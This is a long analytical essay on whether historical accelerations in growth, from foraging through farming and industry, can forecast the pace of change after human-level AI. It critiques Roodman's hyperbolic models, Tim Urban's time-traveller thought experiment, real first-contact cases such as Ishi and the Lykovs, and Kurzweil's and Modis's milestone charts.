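# Rates of progress across history as a guide to the speed of change after human-level AI

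## The three eras, and how their rates of change are compared

People lived by hunting and gathering for hundreds of thousands of years, by farming for roughly ten thousand, and with industry for about two hundred and fifty. Farming changed the world far faster than hunting and gathering had, and industry changed it faster again. Because the gaps between these great changes have been shrinking, some writers infer that the next gap may be shorter still, and that the change that follows may be faster than any that people now alive have known. The usual candidate for that change is human-level AI, meaning artificial intelligence able to do nearly all the mental work that people do.

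Forecasters of AI turn to history partly because no one has a record of what economies do once machines can take over most mental work. They can reason from details such as how the machines work, what they cost and where the bottlenecks lie. Or they can take the outside view, which means setting those details aside and predicting from similar cases, as a homeowner might expect a new kitchen to take four months because the neighbours' kitchens did. For AI, there are only two similar cases, the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

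Even two cases can cast doubt on the assumption that economies naturally grow by about 3 per cent a year, as the world economy does now. *Historical economic growth trends*, by AI Impacts, a research project that gathers evidence for AI forecasting, reports that past growth rates span five orders of magnitude, so the fastest is roughly 100,000 times the slowest. AI Impacts also reports that growth over the last half-century has fallen well behind the long-run trend, and leaves open which of the two patterns deserves more weight.

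### Foraging, farming and industry

*Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* (Longman and Shaw, 2025) dates the earliest evidence of our species to about 300,000 years ago. For nearly all the time since, people hunted and gathered their food and made tools from stone, wood and bone with little processing.

Farming began about 12,000 years ago. It arose separately in about a dozen places and then spread, reaching southern Europe around 8,000 years ago and northern Europe only around 4,000 years ago. This was fast compared with evolution but slow by other standards. Farmers controlled which plants and animals reproduced, and they could store a surplus, which let them settle in one place and feed people who did not farm. Longman and Shaw trace specialised trades, property, social rank and the first towns to these changes. Population had grown slowly and sometimes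 fallen among foragers, but it now began to grow more steadily.

The Industrial Revolution started in Britain in the late 1700s. Coal-powered machines took over work once done by muscle, and farm labourers moved to factory towns. Manchester's population grew sixfold between 1771 and 1831, and London's went from about 1 million in 1800 to over 6.5 million in 1900. Longman and Shaw note that people have used more energy since 1950 than in the 12,000 years before that.

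The lengths of the eras are not a reliable basis for a forecast, because the result depends on when foraging is taken to have begun. Counted from the start of *Homo sapiens*, foraging lasted about 288,000 years. Farming lasted about 11,750 years, up to the Industrial Revolution, which is roughly a twenty-fifth as long. If industry in turn lasts a twenty-fifth as long as farming did, its era will end after some 480 years, in the 2200s. But hunting is older than *Homo sapiens*. *Sedentary behavior and cardiovascular disease risk*, which takes an evolutionary view of physical activity, places the shift to hunted and scavenged meat about 2.5 million years ago, at the origin of the genus *Homo*. Counted from then, foraging lasted over 200 times as long as farming, and by the same method the industrial era should have ended before 1840. Each era is still shorter than the one before, but the forecast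 date moves by four centuries. Most of the serious work compares rates of growth instead.

### Doubling times, and two kinds of growth

The most convenient way to state a growth rate is as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. A quantity growing at a steady g per cent a year doubles in about 70/g years. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, Roodman (2020) estimates that the world economy doubled between 2000 and 2019. Its doubling time was therefore 19 years, which means it grew about 3.7 per cent a year.

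Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time stays the same. In superexponential growth, the percentage rate rises and doubling times tend to shorten. Hyperbolic growth is superexponential growth in which the percentage rate rises as a power of the quantity's size. The table gives the simplest case, where the percentage rate doubles whenever the quantity doubles.

| Size | Year reached, exponential growth | Year reached, hyperbolic growth |
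|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 200 | 150 |
| 8 | 300 | 175 |
| 16 | 400 | 187.5 |
| 32 | 500 | 193.75 |

The exponential series grows without limit, but its size is finite on every date. In the hyperbolic series, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the first takes 100 years, the next 50, then 25, 12.5 and so on. The total never exceeds 200 years, however many doublings are included, so the size grows without limit as year 200 approaches. (The formula is size = 200 / (200 − t), where t is the year; at t = 200 it divides by zero.) Growth can also keep speeding up without becoming infinite by a fixed date. If the doublings took 100 years, then 50, 33, 25, 20 and so on, each would be shorter than the last, but their total would have no upper limit, so the size would be finite on every date.

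Roodman uses a toy economy to show how growth could be hyperbolic. It starts with one unit each of workers, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, reinvestment doubles every input. Doubling the workers, capital and skills creates a second copy of the economy, which doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises from 1 to 4. With four times as much to reinvest, each input then grows from 2 to 6, and tripling every input multiplies output by nine, to 36. After another generation, output is 1,764. If technology stays fixed, output only doubles each generation: 1, 2, 4, 8. Growth accelerates because the economy spends part of its output on better methods, which improve the use of everything else.

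Nobody takes the infinity literally. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve of this type to world population and jokingly announced that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968, as Roodman recounts, and has halved since. He takes an infinity in a model as a sign that the model is being used outside the range where it is accurate. For one thing, new techniques take time to spread, and an economy that advances in finite steps, like the toy one, becomes very large without becoming infinite. Growth to a very large size would still be a striking result, and it is the part of the argument that matters for AI.

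### Output, and population as a stand-in for it

Most of these comparisons use gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of all goods and services produced in the world in a year. No one recorded this in 5000 BCE, but historians can roughly estimate how many people were alive, using ancient censuses and other evidence. For most of history, population works nearly as well as GWP for these comparisons.

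In a Malthusian economy, named after Thomas Malthus, extra output leads to a larger population, and income per person stays near subsistence. For example, if a village learns to get a tenth more grain from the same fields, everyone eats better for a while and more children survive. The population grows until there are about a tenth more people, each eating roughly what their great-grandparents ate. Most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800, so growth in GWP before then came mostly from population growth. Roodman's series starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people at $400 each (a standard estimate of subsistence, in 1990 dollars), for a GWP of $1.6 billion.

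When researchers estimate early gross world product (GWP) by multiplying population by a near-constant income per person, the GWP series adds almost no information beyond population. Agreement between the two series about the years before 1800 therefore doesn't confirm either one. Population also mainly reflects inventions that helped feed people, such as better ploughs, and not others, such as better telescopes.

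Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, added an effect in the other direction, from population to technology. One person's use of an idea leaves it just as available to everyone else, so a larger population, which has more people to come up with ideas, improves technology faster for all. Combined with Malthus, this creates a loop in which more people invent faster, faster invention produces more food, and more food supports more people. The population's growth rate is then proportional to its size, which is the rule behind the hyperbolic column in the table.

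The loop broke as societies grew rich and shifted to small families, a change called the demographic transition, and higher output stopped producing more people. AI Impacts suggests that this limit might loosen if machine intelligence can substitute for human labour. Extra output could then buy computers that add to the workforce, without the twenty years it takes to raise a human worker. This possibility is the main reason people who study AI are interested in a pattern in prehistoric population figures. We can't tell from history whether machines would substitute for people completely enough to restart the loop.

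Some definitions also use GWP. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and some authors define this more precisely as GWP growth of about 20 to 30 per cent a year, which means GWP doubles every two and a half to four years. Growth of 30 per cent or more a year, about ten times the recent rate, is called explosive growth. Calling a system transformative is therefore a claim about its effects, and it already includes a comparison with those revolutions. "Human-level" describes only what a system can do, so it takes a further argument to show that human-level AI would be transformative.

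### Early statements of the idea

The idea is older than the electronic computer. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), the American historian Henry Adams measured progress by coal. World output had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900, while each ton came to yield three or four times as much power. He had no figures for earlier centuries, so he guessed at doubling times of twenty-five or fifty years and remarked that the period mattered little until one accepted the acceleration itself. He expected Americans of the year 2000 to control unlimited power. The word "singularity", which mathematicians use for a point where a quantity becomes infinite or undefined, entered the discussion half a century later. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, a memoir of his late friend and fellow mathematician, recalled a conversation about technology and ways of living changing ever faster, as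 if "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, proposed a mechanism. A machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, combined the two ideas, starting from the century's accelerating technology and arguing that progress would go much faster once greater-than-human intelligence drove it. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

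Vinge saw that he had joined two different ideas. He wrote that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the matter. This difference affects what history can support. A long acceleration might continue through AI, continue through something else, or stop. Good's argument would be no stronger or weaker if the world economy had grown slowly and steadily since the Bronze Age.

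### What "progress" may mean

Adams measured coal, Kremer counted people, and the conversation Ulam remembered was about "the mode of human life". Calling all of these different things progress causes a good deal of confusion. The word may mean change that a person would notice, meaning how strange the streets, work and talk of one period would seem to someone from another. It may also mean technical capability, which is what people can do with the tools and knowledge they have, or it may mean economic output.

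Growth in output often doesn't match changes in living standards or technological capability. In a Malthusian economy, a doubling of output mostly means twice as many people living much as before. In a rich country today, it means that each person has about twice as much. Early industrial Britain is less clear. Longman and Shaw write that living standards generally deteriorated despite rapid economic growth, and historians still argue over how badly and for how long, but few would infer ordinary people's living standards directly from output figures. Capability can also stall in one field while output grows. World output kept growing in the half-century before Roodman wrote, but he observes that the first moon landing and the Boeing 747 were both already that old, and contrasts that half-century of aeronautics with the one before it.

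Different kinds of evidence about the pace of history therefore measure different sorts of progress. Population and GWP series measure output. Lists of milestones mostly record capability, as judged by whoever compiled them, and tests of AI systems also measure capability. Noticeable change has no official statistics, though the writer Tim Urban half-jokingly proposed a unit for it, the Die Progress Unit, which is the amount of progress that would shock a traveller from the past to death. A large jump in one of the three need not bring an equal jump in the others. AI could become far more capable for some years before output rose much, and output could double without everyday surroundings changing enough to startle a visitor from the decade before.

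## Thought experiments about travellers from the past

Some writers have tried to compare the pace of noticeable change in different periods by imagining someone moved from one period to a later one and asking how that person would cope. The best-known version is in Tim Urban's *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2015), the first half of a long essay on his blog, Wait But Why.

### From 1750 to 2015

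Urban imagines taking a time machine to 1750 and bringing a man back to 2015. In the man's world, transport relies on animals, and sending word quickly over a distance means shouting or firing a cannon. In 2015, he sees cars going by on a highway and talks to people who were across an ocean earlier that day. He watches a match being played 1,000 miles away and hears music performed fifty years earlier. Urban uses a phone to take the man's picture, show him his position on a map and let him chat face to face with someone across the country. All this happens before the man hears about the internet, nuclear weapons or the International Space Station. Urban thinks "surprising" and "mind-blowing" are too weak to describe the man's reaction, and that the man might actually die.

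The man gets jealous and wants to do the same to somebody else. He returns to 1750, goes back about the same number of years again, and brings someone from 1500 to see his own time. This guest learns startling things about space and physics and has to redraw his map of the world, but everyday life, including travel and communication, is not very different from what he knows. Much of what he sees would shock him, but it wouldn't kill him. To find someone who would die of shock, the man from 1750 has to go back much farther, perhaps to 12,000 BC, before farming, and bring a hunter-gatherer to see churches, empires and ocean-going ships.

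The hunter-gatherer from 12,000 BC then repeats the experiment. He brings forward a man from 24,000 BC, who is unimpressed by the world 12,000 years later. To find a visitor who would die of shock, he must go back more than 100,000 years, to someone who has never encountered fire or language.

A Die Progress Unit, or DPU, is enough progress to kill a traveller from the past with shock. Urban estimated that one DPU took over 100,000 years among hunter-gatherers, about 12,000 years after people began farming, and only a couple of hundred years after the Industrial Revolution. Drawing on the futurist Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", he suggested that the next might take a couple of decades, so that someone from 2015 might find 2030 as overwhelming as the man from 1750 found 2015.

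Urban also told the story in a talk reported by Knowledge at Wharton, the online magazine of the University of Pennsylvania's business school. In that version, the traveller from 1750 was George Washington and the one from 1500 was Leonardo da Vinci, though Urban had "a hard time thinking da Vinci would die". He concluded that DPUs are getting dramatically shorter and that we therefore live in an abnormal time.

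### Extrapolating the intervals

If we take the numbers at face value, the first interval (100,000 years) is at least 8 times as long as the second (12,000 years), which is about 45 times as long as the third (the 265 years from 1750 to 2015). The length of the next interval depends on which ratio, if either, continues.

| Assumption about the next interval | Length | Next fatal shock |
|---|---|---|
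| As long as the last one | 265 years | 2280 |
| 8 times shorter | 33 years | 2048 |
| 45 times shorter | 6 years | 2021 |
| About 250 times shorter, because the ratio itself keeps rising | 1 year | 2016 |

The last row comes from multiplying again by the ratio of 45 to 8, which is between five and six. Urban's estimate of a couple of decades lies inside this range, but the range is so wide that almost any estimate would. The predictions in two of the rows have already failed. A person who travelled from 2015 to 2021 would have found people in masks and many empty offices, and would have wanted an explanation, but the shock would not have killed him.

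The intervals are just as imprecise. Urban considers only two visitors to 1750, one from 250 years earlier who lives and one from nearly 14,000 years earlier who dies, so the threshold could lie anywhere between them. If a city-dweller from 3000 BC would also have died, the farming interval falls to under 5,000 years, the two ratios become roughly 21 and 18, and the next interval is 13 to 15 years.

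The earliest interval is even less certain, because it depends on when people first had fire and language. Archaeologists have found traces of fire about a million years old in Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa, and nobody knows when language began. A first interval of a million years would be 83 times as long as the farming interval, and repeating that ratio would put the next shock three years after 2015.

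Urban used 2015 as the end point because he was writing then. But the man from 1750 might also have died of shock in 1950, when there were airliners, televisions and atomic bombs. The last interval would then be 200 years and the farming interval 60 times as long, so the next one should have lasted between three and 25 years if the pattern had held. This implies that a traveller from 1950 would have died of shock on arriving in 1975, if not earlier, and it is hard to find anyone who believes that.

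Urban's intervals also shrink too fast for exponential growth, although in the Wharton talk he described progress as having gone from linear to exponential. If a DPU means multiplying something by a fixed factor, say making people ten times as capable, exponential growth makes every DPU take equally long. If it means adding a fixed amount, exponential growth shortens the intervals, but the third would always be at least about 58 per cent as long as the second. Urban's third interval is about 2 per cent as long as his second. His figures, if they measured anything, would therefore require superexponential growth, which is a much stronger claim than exponential growth.

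Forecasters can make this mistake even with a quantity that anyone can look up. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to direct MIT's AI laboratory, gave an example in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, a 2017 essay in MIT Technology Review. The storage on an iPod costing $400 or less grew from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. When raising funds, Brooks used to show sponsors this trend and ask what people would do with so much memory in their pockets. If storage had kept doubling every year, the 2017 model would have held 160,000 gigabytes, but the best iPhone on sale that year held 256. The doubling stopped once the device could hold any reasonable person's music, photos and apps, because there was no longer much reason to pay for more. Urban has fewer data points than Brooks did, three rather than five, and each of Urban's is a guess.

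### Shorter journeys within the industrial era

Urban's last interval covers all of industrial history, so he can't tell whether change sped up or slowed down within it. Two other writers imagined travellers crossing shorter intervals.

Richard Florida, who studies cities and work, opens *The Rise of the Creative Class, Revisited*, the tenth-anniversary edition of his best-known book (2002), with two time travellers. One man goes from 1900 to the 1950s, and another goes from the 1950s to the present day. The first leaves a world of horse-drawn carriages and finds highways full of cars, aeroplanes overhead, skyscrapers, and bridges where he remembers ferries. His house has a refrigerator, a washing machine and a television, and a pill or an injection deals with illnesses that used to kill people. The second man can drive to work, or catch a train at the same station on the same line. His television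 has more channels, but he can still find his favourite programmes. He may ask where the robots are, and he soon learns to use a computer because its keyboard is like a typewriter's.

Judged by visible technology, the first man has had the bigger shock. But Florida argues that the second man has met the deeper change, which becomes clear after a few weeks. The man from 1900 discovers that the offices of the 1950s run much as his did, with the same career ladder, the same suits, and hardly any women except secretaries. The man from the 1950s finds managers in jeans, some of them women and some of them not white. His jokes offend people, and he has to smoke in the car park. He sees same-sex couples in the street, and his colleagues seem to work constantly without ever being at the office.

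Rip Van Winkle is an early example of a traveller from the past. In Washington Irving's 1819 story, he sleeps for twenty years, through the American Revolution. The political change catches him out when he wakes and announces that he is a loyal subject of King George.

Florida's verdict depends heavily on his choice of traveller. His man from 1900 works in a factory or an office, but around four in ten American workers that year were on farms, and a far smaller share were by the 1950s. A farmer's son from 1900 would have found daily life in a 1950s suburb, with a commute, quite new, and his sister would have found that she could vote. Florida's book is about a social transformation that he dates to recent decades, and his choice of traveller makes the decades before it look calm.

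The physicist Tom Murphy ran almost the same experiment, focusing on technology. In *You Call this Progress?* (2015), a post on his blog Do the Math, one person travels from 1885 to 1950 and another from 1950 to 2015. He thinks the first would clearly be more bewildered, because cars, aircraft, radio, television and atomic bombs would all be new to him. The visitor from 1950 would take a mobile phone for a cordless telephone and a computer for an interactive television. Murphy claims that no major invention had arrived in his 45 years, though he admits this is a slight overstatement. Computers, lasers and mobile phones all predate his birth in 1970, and he counts most of what followed as refinement. Like Roodman, he uses flight as an example. The first Moon landing came less than 66 years after the first aeroplane, but people stopped going to the Moon after 1972.

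Murphy's way of counting favours the earlier period because he treats the computer as a kind of television but counts the car, radio and aeroplane as new. By the same reasoning, a car is a horseless carriage, radio is a wireless telegraph, and the aeroplane is a late addition to human flight, which began with balloons in 1783. He also credits 1885 with the telephone, which existed by then but was in hardly any homes. His case is still reasonable, because it doesn't rest on any single gadget, and the economist Robert Gordon reached a similar view by comparing what American households contained. It also agrees with the AI Impacts finding that output growth over the last half-century fell behind its long-run trend.

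Urban's broad pattern could still be right, since a long acceleration can include a slow half-century. But if visible technology changed less from 1950 to 2015 than in the 65 years before, the most recent evidence counts against Urban's conclusion that the next shock would come sooner still. Each of the three writers also has his traveller react in a way that suits his argument, which is reason to be suspicious. Urban was introducing readers to superintelligence, Florida was introducing them to a new social class, and Murphy was worried that faith in unstoppable progress would leave people unprepared for energy shortages.

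### Newton and the iPhone

Brooks also uses a traveller, but to warn against this way of thinking about the future. He imagines bringing Isaac Newton from the late 1600s to the present, in the familiar chapel of Trinity College, Cambridge, and handing him an iPhone. Newton sees vivid colours in the dark, watches a film of the English countryside, hears church music he knows, and uses two fingers to zoom in on the pages of his own annotated copy of the *Principia*.

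Newton invented calculus and explained how white light splits into colours, but Brooks doubts that he could say even roughly how the phone works. Newton never managed to separate chemistry from alchemy, and he lived about a century before anyone understood electricity scientifically. Brooks suggests that Newton might assume the phone works for ever, as a prism does, and never guess that it needs charging. Because it makes light without fire, he might also think it can turn lead into gold.

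The point of the story is that someone who doesn't understand how a technology works cannot tell what its limits are. Brooks thought many people who argued about artificial general intelligence were in this position. They could credit it with any power, and no one could prove them wrong.

That is a fair objection to some forecasts, but the same ignorance can also keep people from seeing what a technology will soon do. In the same essay, Brooks wrote that a program able to label a photograph as "people playing Frisbee in a park" had no chance of answering whether a person can eat a Frisbee. He was an expert describing technology he could examine, and he was right about the programs of 2017. By 2023, the public could give a chatbot a photograph and get sensible answers to questions like that.

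Newton's case raises a different difficulty for Urban's experiment. The phone would amaze him largely because he couldn't see how it worked, so his amazement is a poor guide to how much it had changed people's lives. Billions of people eat food grown with synthetic fertiliser, but a traveller from 1750 could ignore a sack of its white grains and then die of shock at seeing a television.

A great change in what people can do can also leave their surroundings much as they were. Brooks gives several examples of how long equipment stays in use. The US Air Force was flying bombers that dated from the early 1960s and planned to keep them until at least 2040. He had seen factory computers running software from 1990, and he lived in a building from 1904. Replacing physical things costs money, so owners tend to keep them while they work. This may partly explain why Florida's time traveller from the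 1950s recognised the railway station.

### What shock can and cannot measure

DPUs cannot be added or divided like ordinary units, because the only possible results are that the traveller dies or survives. If Urban's traveller had survived, there would be no way to tell whether he had experienced nine-tenths of a DPU or a hundredth. The result would also depend on the traveller, since a ship's captain and a nervous clerk from the same street in 1750 would presumably react differently. Every verdict is Urban's own guess, so a reader who thinks that da Vinci would have died if brought to 1750 has no way to settle the disagreement.

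Urban's choice of dates is a bigger problem than his judgments about how the travellers would react. He stops his machine in 12,000 BC, shortly before farming began, and in 1750, shortly before industrialization. So his second interval is roughly the length of the farming era, and his third is the length of the industrial era so far. Anyone who already believes in the two revolutions will get his result. The experiment therefore presents the three eras vividly, but it isn't additional evidence that they happened at the speeds people suppose. A fairer version would draw pairs of dates at random, describe ordinary life at each, and ask historians to rate the differences without telling them what the ratings were for.

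A fair version of the thought experiment would also have to choose places at random. Urban's traveller arrives among highways and smartphones, but in 2015 roughly a billion people had no electricity at home. In some of their villages, a farmer from 1750 would have been puzzled by many things but would also have recognised a good deal.

Shock probably also has a ceiling. If the man from 1750 would already have died of shock in 1950, his death in 2015 doesn't show how much changed in the 65 years between, and bringing him to 2115 wouldn't show how much changed in the century after 2015. Similarly, Newton would be about as lost with the first iPhone as with one made fifteen years later. This is a serious weakness for predicting what happens after human-level AI, because a forecaster wants to know whether change would be twice as fast as now or a hundred times as fast, and a traveller from far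 enough back would react identically to both.

The travellers in these thought experiments skip the years in which people adapt to change. A person aged 10 in 1885 who lived to 75 saw the same changes as Murphy's first visitor, but one year at a time, and met the cars, the radio and the bomb in an order that made some sense. Brooks expects something similar with AI. He argued that very intelligent machines will not suddenly surprise anyone, because less intelligent ones will have come first and people will have changed the world around them along the way. This is plausible if the steps are years apart, but less so as they get closer together. A DPU every six years would leave very little time to get used to anything. How much AI would shock people therefore depends a good deal on how fast they adapt, which these thought experiments don't measure.

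### People who met the modern world suddenly

A few real people have come close to making the journey Urban imagined. They can't stand in for people of the distant past, because they were contemporaries of those they met, with histories just as long. But their reactions are on record, whereas Urban invented those of his travellers.

In August 1911 a starving man of about fifty appeared at a slaughterhouse near Oroville, California. He was the last known member of the Yahi, a small hunting and gathering people. Settlers had killed most of them by about 1870, and the survivors had hidden in the hills ever since. Two anthropologists at the University of California, Alfred Kroeber and Thomas Waterman, brought him to San Francisco, where he lived in the university's museum. He would not give his name, so Kroeber called him Ishi, the Yahi word for "man".

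By Urban's reckoning, Ishi had crossed one DPU and most of another. Theodora Kroeber described his reactions in *Ishi in Two Worlds* (1961). The tall buildings impressed him only moderately, as he knew higher cliffs at home, and an aeroplane mildly amused him. He admired smaller conveniences, such as matches and a window blind on a spring roller. The number of people overwhelmed him. When his hosts took him to see the ocean, he exclaimed at the crowd on the beach. In the Wharton talk, Urban imagined that a hunter-gatherer who had never seen a large crowd might die from seeing one. Ishi closely fit that description, and crowds frightened him badly at first, but within months he was riding the streetcars alone, doing his own shopping and working as an assistant janitor at the museum.

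Ishi did have some preparation. For decades the Yahi had watched the settlers from cover, taken food and tools from their cabins, and made arrowheads from their bottle glass. As a boy he had seen trains from a distance, and his mother had told him they were demons that followed white people around and left Indians alone.

The Lykovs had been away for a shorter time. They were Old Believers, members of a Russian religious movement that broke with the official church in the 1600s. They fled into the Siberian forest in 1936 after a Soviet patrol shot a relative. In 1978 a helicopter pilot scouting for a party of geologists noticed their garden on a mountainside, more than 200 kilometres from the nearest settlement. The two youngest of the four children had never seen anyone outside the family. When the geologists walked in, one daughter began to wail that this was a punishment for their sins.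 About half an hour later the family came out of the hut to look at the visitors.

In *Lost in the Taiga*, Vasily Peskov, a Soviet journalist who visited the family for years, recorded what struck them. The father, Karp, had noticed in the 1950s that some stars had begun to cross the sky quickly. These were satellites, and he had worked out that people must be sending up fires of some sort. He refused to believe that anyone had walked on the Moon. Cellophane delighted him because it was like glass but crumpled. His son Dmitry, who might spend a day or two cutting one log into planks, was amazed by a sawmill that did it in moments. At the geologists' camp the family could not resist the television, though they prayed afterwards to make up for watching it. At first they accepted only salt as a gift, but later they took knives, grain and an electric torch. They turned down many other things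 on religious grounds, and the youngest daughter, Agafia, chose to go on living in the forest long after the rest of her family had died.

Contact in New Guinea involved far more people. From 1930 Australian gold prospectors, among them Michael Leahy, walked into the highlands. Outsiders had assumed that the interior was almost empty, but about a million people lived there. They were farmers without metal, and farming in the highlands began thousands of years before it reached northern Europe. For *First Contact* (1983), the film-makers Bob Connolly and Robin Anderson interviewed people who remembered the meeting. Many had believed that the pale strangers were their own dead, returned as spirits. When the first aeroplane landed at Mount Hagen in 1933, onlookers threw themselves to the ground.

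The highlanders did not believe for long that the strangers were spirits. One man hid to watch where the strangers relieved themselves, and people who inspected the excrement decided it smelled like anyone else's. Trade started almost at once. The highlanders wanted steel axes and, even more, seashells, which were valuable so far from the coast. Leahy had shells flown in by the planeload to pay for food and labour. Within about fifty years, people in the same valleys were selling coffee abroad and sending members to a national parliament.

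In all three cases the fear was real but fairly short, and people quickly found uses for whatever met a need they already had. The size of the technological gap doesn't seem to predict what astonished them. A crowd, a scrap of cellophane and a basket of shells all astonished them more than Urban would probably have guessed. This counts against using shock as a measure of progress, but it offers little comfort about sudden change, because people can get used to aeroplanes within a week and still be badly harmed by the encounter that brought them. Ishi died of tuberculosis in 1916. Three of the four Lykov children died in 1981, within three years of the geologists' arrival, and people still disagree about whether the contact had anything to do with it. Leahy's parties shot a number of highlanders.

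Nobody designed these meetings as tests, and the records are biased. Ishi was grieving, depended on his hosts for everything, and spoke a language that none of them knew well. Theodora Kroeber, Alfred's wife, never met Ishi and worked from other people's notes and memories. Peskov was writing for Soviet newspaper readers, who wanted to hear about reactions to novelties such as cellophane. In New Guinea, Leahy photographed and filmed the meetings in the 1930s while his men carried rifles, and by the time anyone asked the highlanders for their account, they had been telling the story for fifty years.

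## Counts of historic milestones

Tim Urban took the idea of ever-shorter intervals from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer who tried to support it with data. Kurzweil's best-known evidence is a chart of great events, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, in which the intervals between events seem to shrink.

### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that evolution speeds up because each stage uses the methods the previous stage produced. DNA gave living things a way to record what had worked. Later, a species that could reason and had opposable thumbs made tools and used them to make better ones. He also described a second feedback loop, in which a process that becomes more effective attracts more resources, so its growth rate also increases. Any one method eventually reaches its limits and a new one takes over,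 which he called a paradigm shift.

His main example was computing. He plotted the speed per dollar of 49 machines, from mechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. By his figures, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year after that.

Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling about every decade, and concluded that the 21st century would bring around 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Crediting each decade with the rate it reaches at its end roughly reproduces his figure. The first decade counts as 20 years of progress, the second as 40 and the tenth as 10,240, for a total of 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly within each decade, the total is about 14,800. Either way, the 21st century has 1,024 times as much progress as the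 20th, because ten doublings separate them. The result therefore follows from the doubling time, and if the rate doubled every 20 years, the ratio would be 32.

### The dates that have passed

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) estimated that the 20th century had achieved about 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000 (25 in the 2001 essay). He predicted that people would achieve as much again in 14 years, by 2014, and then again in seven, which means by 2021. If the rate kept doubling each decade, a third such period would have ended around 2025, and a fourth would end around 2028.

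*Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, an appendix by the historian Michael Bess, takes the shrinking from 14 years to seven literally and calls the result absurd. If every stretch took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit in before 2028. The objection to Kurzweil's wording is fair, but if the rate of progress doubles each decade, it stays finite and the stretches shorten more slowly.

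Few people who compare smartphones and cheap gene sequencing with aeroplanes, antibiotics and electric light would say that a second 20th century's worth of progress happened between 2000 and 2014. Kurzweil could disagree, because he never defined a unit of progress. Even for computing, the answer depends on the measure. If progress means the amount of computing power added, computers matched the 20th century by about 2001, because a quantity that doubles every year gains as much in one year as in its entire previous history. If it means the number of doublings, Kurzweil's figures imply about 55 between 1910 and 2000. To match that by 2014, computers would have had to double in speed per dollar every three months, and they improved far more slowly.

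Kurzweil's claims about particular inventions are easier to check. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil answered that it would take five to ten. No such drug was on sale by 2013. The US regulator approved semaglutide for weight loss in 2021, but it works largely by reducing appetite. Kurzweil also accepted a Nobel laureate's estimate that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away at the 2001 rate of progress, and concluded that they would take only 25 calendar years. Those 25 years have passed, and no one is known to have built a free-living machine of that kind. *Halfway to the Singularity*, an essay reviewing his record, reports that many of his predictions for 2009 were still unfulfilled in 2012 but had come true by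 2020. He often predicted the right developments but expected them too soon, which is a problem for a theory about the speed of progress.

### The chart and its fifteen lists

Kurzweil's chart has a dot for each milestone. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago it happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step along an axis multiplies the number by ten. About two billion years separate the first life from the first complex cells, and 14 years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web. The dots in between lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

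This line doesn't fit well with a rate of progress that doubles every decade. If the rate had doubled every decade and the gaps around 1980 were 14 years, the gaps around 1580 would have been 2<sup>40</sup> times as long, or about 15 trillion years, over a thousand times the age of the universe. On the chart, the gap is roughly proportional to the time before the present, so the rate doubles whenever that time halves. For example, it doubled once between 10,000 and 5,000 years ago. Doubling takes a decade only when it starts about 20 years before the present.

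Kurzweil said that the line didn't depend on his own choice of events, because fifteen lists from different sources gave the same result. The lists came from the physicist and business forecaster Theodore Modis. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) had begun with 20 milestones that he and his colleagues brainstormed. Critics said this choice might be biased, so he collected twelve lists by other people. These included a museum timeline, an encyclopaedia entry, several works on human origins and Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into a year. Modis supplied the precise dates for some of these twelve lists. Eleven of them did not cover the 20th century, so he added a thirteenth list of his own, and acknowledged that the others had influenced it. Kurzweil's last two lists are a later one by Modis and one by Richard Coren,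 which Modis had also analysed.

Modis defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all the milestones were equally important, which makes the complexity each one adds inversely proportional to the gap that follows it. The rise in his measure of complexity therefore contains no information beyond the dates. He sorted the 302 dates into 28 clusters using time buckets that grew wider towards the past, and he chose the buckets so that each would hold one cluster.

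Modis fitted two curves to the milestones. In the exponential one, each gap was about 2.1 times shorter than the one before, so all future milestones would arrive within about 26 years, much as the doublings do in hyperbolic growth. The other was logistic, or S-shaped, with growth that speeds up until a midpoint and then slows towards a ceiling. It put the peak rate of change around 1990 and the next milestones near 2038, 2083 and 2152. The logistic curve fitted somewhat better, but the difference was too small to rule out either.

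Modis, Kurzweil's main supplier of data, drew the opposite conclusion from it. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), a review of Kurzweil's book, he accused Kurzweil of neglecting basic scientific practice, such as precise definitions, careful checks of the data and estimates of uncertainty. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argued that natural growth which looks exponential always turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. He also objected to Kurzweil's talk of a "knee" where an exponential curve suddenly takes off, because an exponential has no such point and the apparent knee moves when the scale of the graph changes.

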